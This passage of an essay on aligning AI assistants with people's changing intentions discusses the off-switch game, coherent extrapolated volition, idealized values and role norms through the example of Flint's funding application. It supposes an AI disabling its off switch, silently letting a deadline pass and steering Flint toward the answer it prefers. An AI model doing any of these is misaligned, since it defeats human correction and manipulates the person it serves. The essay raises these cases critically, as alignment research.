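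The first part is what the robot can expect to learn from her, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the first part disappears as the robot becomes certain, but the second remains. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any robot belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

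Overriding a person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. The danger is that a machine can treat an adult the same way. After ten answers, the machine that assumed Flint's goal was fixed was almost certain that he wanted a company. If he now says "don't send it", that machine will treat this as a slip. Because it wrongly assumes his goal cannot change, it is hardest to correct just after his goal has changed.

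A machine that is right about a person's goal may still have reason to defer, because the person may know something about the world that it doesn't. Flint, for example, may have heard that the funder is about to go out of business. But this reason weakens as the machine learns more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that in their game, the off switch is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and decide for itself.

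A designer could try to keep the machine uncertain by making it discount what it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the machine less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. For example, an assistant that never became sure what Flint wanted would have to ask him about every bolt.

Another approach separates the wish to stop a machine from the goal the machine is pursuing. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a special case of the assistance game in which the person's message includes a shutdown command as well as her preferences. The machine can block or cause its own shutdown, and the aim is a machine that does neither and still works well when left on. If the assistant were such a machine, Flint could stop the application without first convincing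 it that he no longer wanted a company.

### When there is no goal to be certain of

On the formed-goal view, there may be no fact on Thursday about whether Flint wants the company. If so, the assistant can't be certain whether he does, however well it knows him. Whether sending the application would be good depends on a decision he will make at the weekend, and the assistant can take that decision into account only by waiting for it. The sums in the table still work if we read 60% as the chance that he will decide to keep the company. Goals that a person hasn't formed yet therefore restore a reason to defer.

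The reason disappears again if the assistant can predict him. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that he will give up the company by Saturday. Asking him then has almost no value if his answers are reliable, and negative value if they aren't. The assistant could let the deadline pass without telling him, before he had decided anything. In the off-switch game, a goal that the machine can foresee counts the same as one that already exists.

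Predicting his goal may require predicting what the assistant will do. Suppose he will choose the hobby if he visits the flying site on Friday and the company if he meets an enthusiastic funder first. An assistant that foresees both outcomes can choose between them when it suggests how he should spend Friday. Asking him on Saturday would offer little protection, because he would sincerely give the answer the assistant had arranged.

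Even if the assistant had no influence over Flint, it might matter that he made the decision himself, as it did for Chang's hiring committee. A designer could build this into the assistant's reward. For example, giving up the company could be worth 10 if Flint has decided to do it and 4 if the assistant decides for him. The assistant would then gain 6 by waiting, however well it can predict his decision.

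But the assistant will also weigh those 6 points against everything else it values. If waiting until Saturday lost it 7 points, it would decide for Flint on Thursday. A designer who thinks the decision belongs to Flint would probably prefer a rule that forbids the assistant from making it, however the points add up.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) go further, arguing that alignment with human intent is not enough for safety and that preserving people's long-term agency may be a more robust standard. By that standard, the assistant should consider whether Flint can apply again next year. If he can't, letting the deadline pass would take away a choice he might still want to make. But sending the application would be no better if it bound him to run the company for five years.

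### What a wiser Flint would want

If the assistant can predict what Flint will want on Saturday, it could also try to predict what he would want after years of learning and thought. Yudkowsky proposed something like this for humankind. An AI system would serve people's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what they would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they want to be, and had developed further together. The system would act where these wishes agreed.

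Yudkowsky was writing about a superintelligence acting for all of humanity, and he described the idea as a starting point. The system would first work out what people would want it to do, which might be to shut down or replace itself with something else. But his description of how such predictions can fail also applies to Flint and his assistant. *Spread* is Yudkowsky's term for unpredictability in someone's extrapolated wishes, as when Flint could end up wanting either the company or the hobby. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when Flint would resent both having a company and having given it up. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Flint as he is now.

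Yudkowsky wants the system to wait and leave options open where the future depends on decisions that humanity has not yet made. He also wants it to give more weight to warnings from people's distant future selves than to their positive requests. If those selves would value cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody now can understand, the system should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Similarly, the assistant has a reason to warn Flint if a much wiser Flint would regret signing a five-year contract, but the wiser Flint's devotion to something the present one can't understand is a poor reason to start building it.

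He is stricter about people who help one another. Someone helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that. The assistant might predict Flint better than a friend could, but as long as its predictions can be wrong, the same caution seems sensible.

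Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, raises a problem that better prediction would not solve. He examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an ideal version of her would value, and asks how we are supposed to idealize her. This is easy for a robot with "maximize paperclips" written into its program, because we can give it more knowledge and intelligence and check that it still wants paperclips. People have a jumble of desires, beliefs and habits instead of a written goal. We can't choose a way of idealizing them by checking that it preserves their values, because on this view we need the idealized version to know what those values are.

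Suppose an altruist learns that a certain novel, which contains no false statements, would turn her into an egoist. Should her ideal self have read it? She says now that it would corrupt her, but after reading it she would say that it had opened her eyes. Flint's ideal self raises the same problem. If the procedure for constructing it began with ten years of running a company, he might then think a hobby was a waste of his talent. If it began with ten years of flying and tinkering, he might think the company had been vanity. Giving him both experiences doesn't solve the problem if the first changes how he takes the second.

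Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the procedure. We could specify it without consulting the person, for instance by giving her full information. But she can't resolve a conflict between two things she values from facts alone, and a mind that could hold all the facts might be too alien for her to trust. We could use her present opinions about how she should reflect, but she may be torn or mistaken about that too. Or we could use the opinions she would have after reflecting, but that is circular. Brainwashing could pass this test, because the person may approve of it afterwards.

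Yudkowsky saw part of this problem, admitting that different satisfactory definitions of volition might lead to different results, though he thinks they might also all lead to much the same one. Carlsmith also allows for some agreement, since hardly any procedure would leave him wanting to eat as many bricks as possible. Plausible versions of Flint may well disagree about the company, but nearly all of them would object to lies in the application or to leaving a broken monitor on a hill where paragliders rely on it, so the assistant can safely act on those objections.

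Carlsmith suggests that we can treat our ideal selves as advisers without having to obey them, and that some choices create a person's values instead of discovering them. The assistant could likewise offer its predictions as advice. It could tell Flint that he would probably hate the first two years of running a company and might love the third, and let him decide how much that matters.

### The norms of a good assistant

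Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a similar view of what the assistant should do without relying on an ideal self. They agree that if someone's preferences change only because she learns more, an AI system can aim at the preferences she would have if she were better informed. But preferences can also change because people drift, deliberately take up a new way of life, or are transformed by an experience. In those cases the later preferences need not be better informed than the earlier ones, so we can't decide which to serve on that basis.

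They propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role. A general-purpose assistant should act as a good human assistant would, without assuming that it knows what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it should help her make an informed one without pretending to know which option is best. It should understand that her values can matter more than her immediate request, and let those values change without manipulating or restricting them. It should also respect other people, so it may refuse to help her harm them.

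On Thursday evening, such an assistant would tell Flint that the application is due at midnight and that he has missed two calls with funders. It might ask whether he still wants to apply, and explain what applying would commit him to and when he could next try. It would help him with either choice, but would not send the funder sales figures he had made up.

The proposal is closer to current practice than it sounds. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, the people who compare a chatbot's replies during training usually judge whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless, not what they want for themselves. Developers therefore already train models toward a standard for good replies, though they often describe this as learning human preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single reward is often adequate for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, since people can usually say how much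 comfort they would give up to save time.

Role norms also give a better answer to the problem of prediction. A good secretary who can tell that her boss is about to resign does not hand in his resignation for him, because the decision is not hers to make, however sure she is.

But people expect different things from different helpers. A secretary might send the application as instructed, a coach would probably ask about the missed calls, and a co-founder might argue with him. Flint could find the coach's question helpful or intrusive, and we can't tell from the word "assistant" which kind of helper he should expect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to decide collectively what counts as good assistance. They also rely on a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable ways for someone's values to change, but the attempts to define legitimate change all leave hard cases.

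The assistant still has to estimate what Flint wants, but the norms specify how to act on that estimate, including when he hasn't made up his mind. They are the most useful of the five answers on Thursday because the assistant can follow them without knowing whether Flint has a hidden goal or none at all.

### Something bigger than both

Flint hopes AI will be more than a tactful assistant. The commenter, who doubted that a person and a machine need anything bigger to align with, asked him what he had in mind.

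Flint answered that it would be a mistake to extract someone's intentions at one moment and treat them as fixed, and better to build systems around whatever generates those intentions over time. He gave corrigibility as an example, arguing that we want to be able to modify AI systems later because we believe people can bring their intentions closer to what is actually good, though slowly and with many detours. He did not claim that this belief was true, only that the case for corrigibility depends on it.

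Flint then asked where we would have to look to find out how someone's intentions will develop. He thinks it is a remarkably strong claim that examining the head would be enough, as many people would expect. It means that nothing outside the head matters, yet the world constantly affects what happens inside it. A scan of the head today might be enough only if intentions never changed.

In a later post, he extended this argument to any AI system that examines one part of the world and uses what it finds to decide how to act on the rest. He imagines someone who wants to help a rainforest and its inhabitants flourish but doesn't know what that would involve, so they plan to build an AI system that will learn the answer by studying a human toe. No way of studying the toe seems likely to work, and studying a living rabbit seems little better. Flint asks why we should be confident that a human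 brain contains the answer, and if it does, whether an embryo or a strand of DNA would contain it too. He conjectures from introspection that nobody could have found his present intentions by examining his younger self, because much of what shaped them was still out in the world.

One reader replied that a toe might contain enough information, much as an advanced AI system might work out general relativity from a few frames of a falling apple. The reader worried instead that there would be too much information and the system would pick out the wrong values. Flint answered that the harder problem is knowing whether "values" are the right thing to look for.

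Flint is right that we can't predict a person's intentions only from what is in his head. In spring, Flint didn't know about the wind that would knock over the prototypes or the requests hobbyists would make. But the information we need to predict a goal is not always part of the goal. We can't learn from Fred's head which box holds the diamond, but he wanted the diamond all along. A defender of fixed goals could say that Flint's head already contained what he cared about, and that the world only gave him occasions to act on it.

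A bigger gap in the argument is that knowing what causes someone's intentions isn't enough to decide which causes an AI system should serve. Storms, hobbyists, tiredness, advertisements and flattery can all change someone's intentions. If an AI system should serve whatever generates Flint's intentions, it should apparently serve the flattery too, and perhaps itself, since an assistant also influences him. To exclude the bad causes, we also need a standard for judging which ones improve his intentions.

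Flint's remarks about corrigibility would supply the standard if people do tend to move toward what is actually good. But there are other reasons to want a machine that people can correct. In the off-switch game, the person's goal never changes, and correction is useful because the machine may have misunderstood that goal. Software can also have faults, and people may be entitled to change their minds, even for the worse. So we can't infer from the value of corrigibility that people's intentions are moving toward anything.

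It is also hard to say what the bigger thing would be. Another reader noted that "alignment" suggests alignment *to* something, so if the target isn't human intentions, it seems it must be something greater. Words like "good" are too vague to guide a designer, and more specific ones tend to lead back to a fixed target, such as the goals people would endorse after enough reflection. Flint agreed that explicit language for the target is hard to find. Until someone finds it, nobody can test whether a machine is helping a person get closer to that target.

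Changing intentions therefore don't show that there is a standard above both person and machine. They do support the more modest conclusion that an assistant should learn from Flint and also help him learn from the wind, the phone network and the paragliders, because his intentions have been changing in response to them.

Some of what Flint learns there may count against his intentions, whatever he wants. A paraglider who trusts a false reading can get hurt, and that would be bad even if Flint had stopped caring about accuracy. In that sense, something outside both him and the assistant should guide the project. But it may not settle whether he should run a company, because paragliders would be equally well served if he built safe, accurate monitors as a business or in his spare time.
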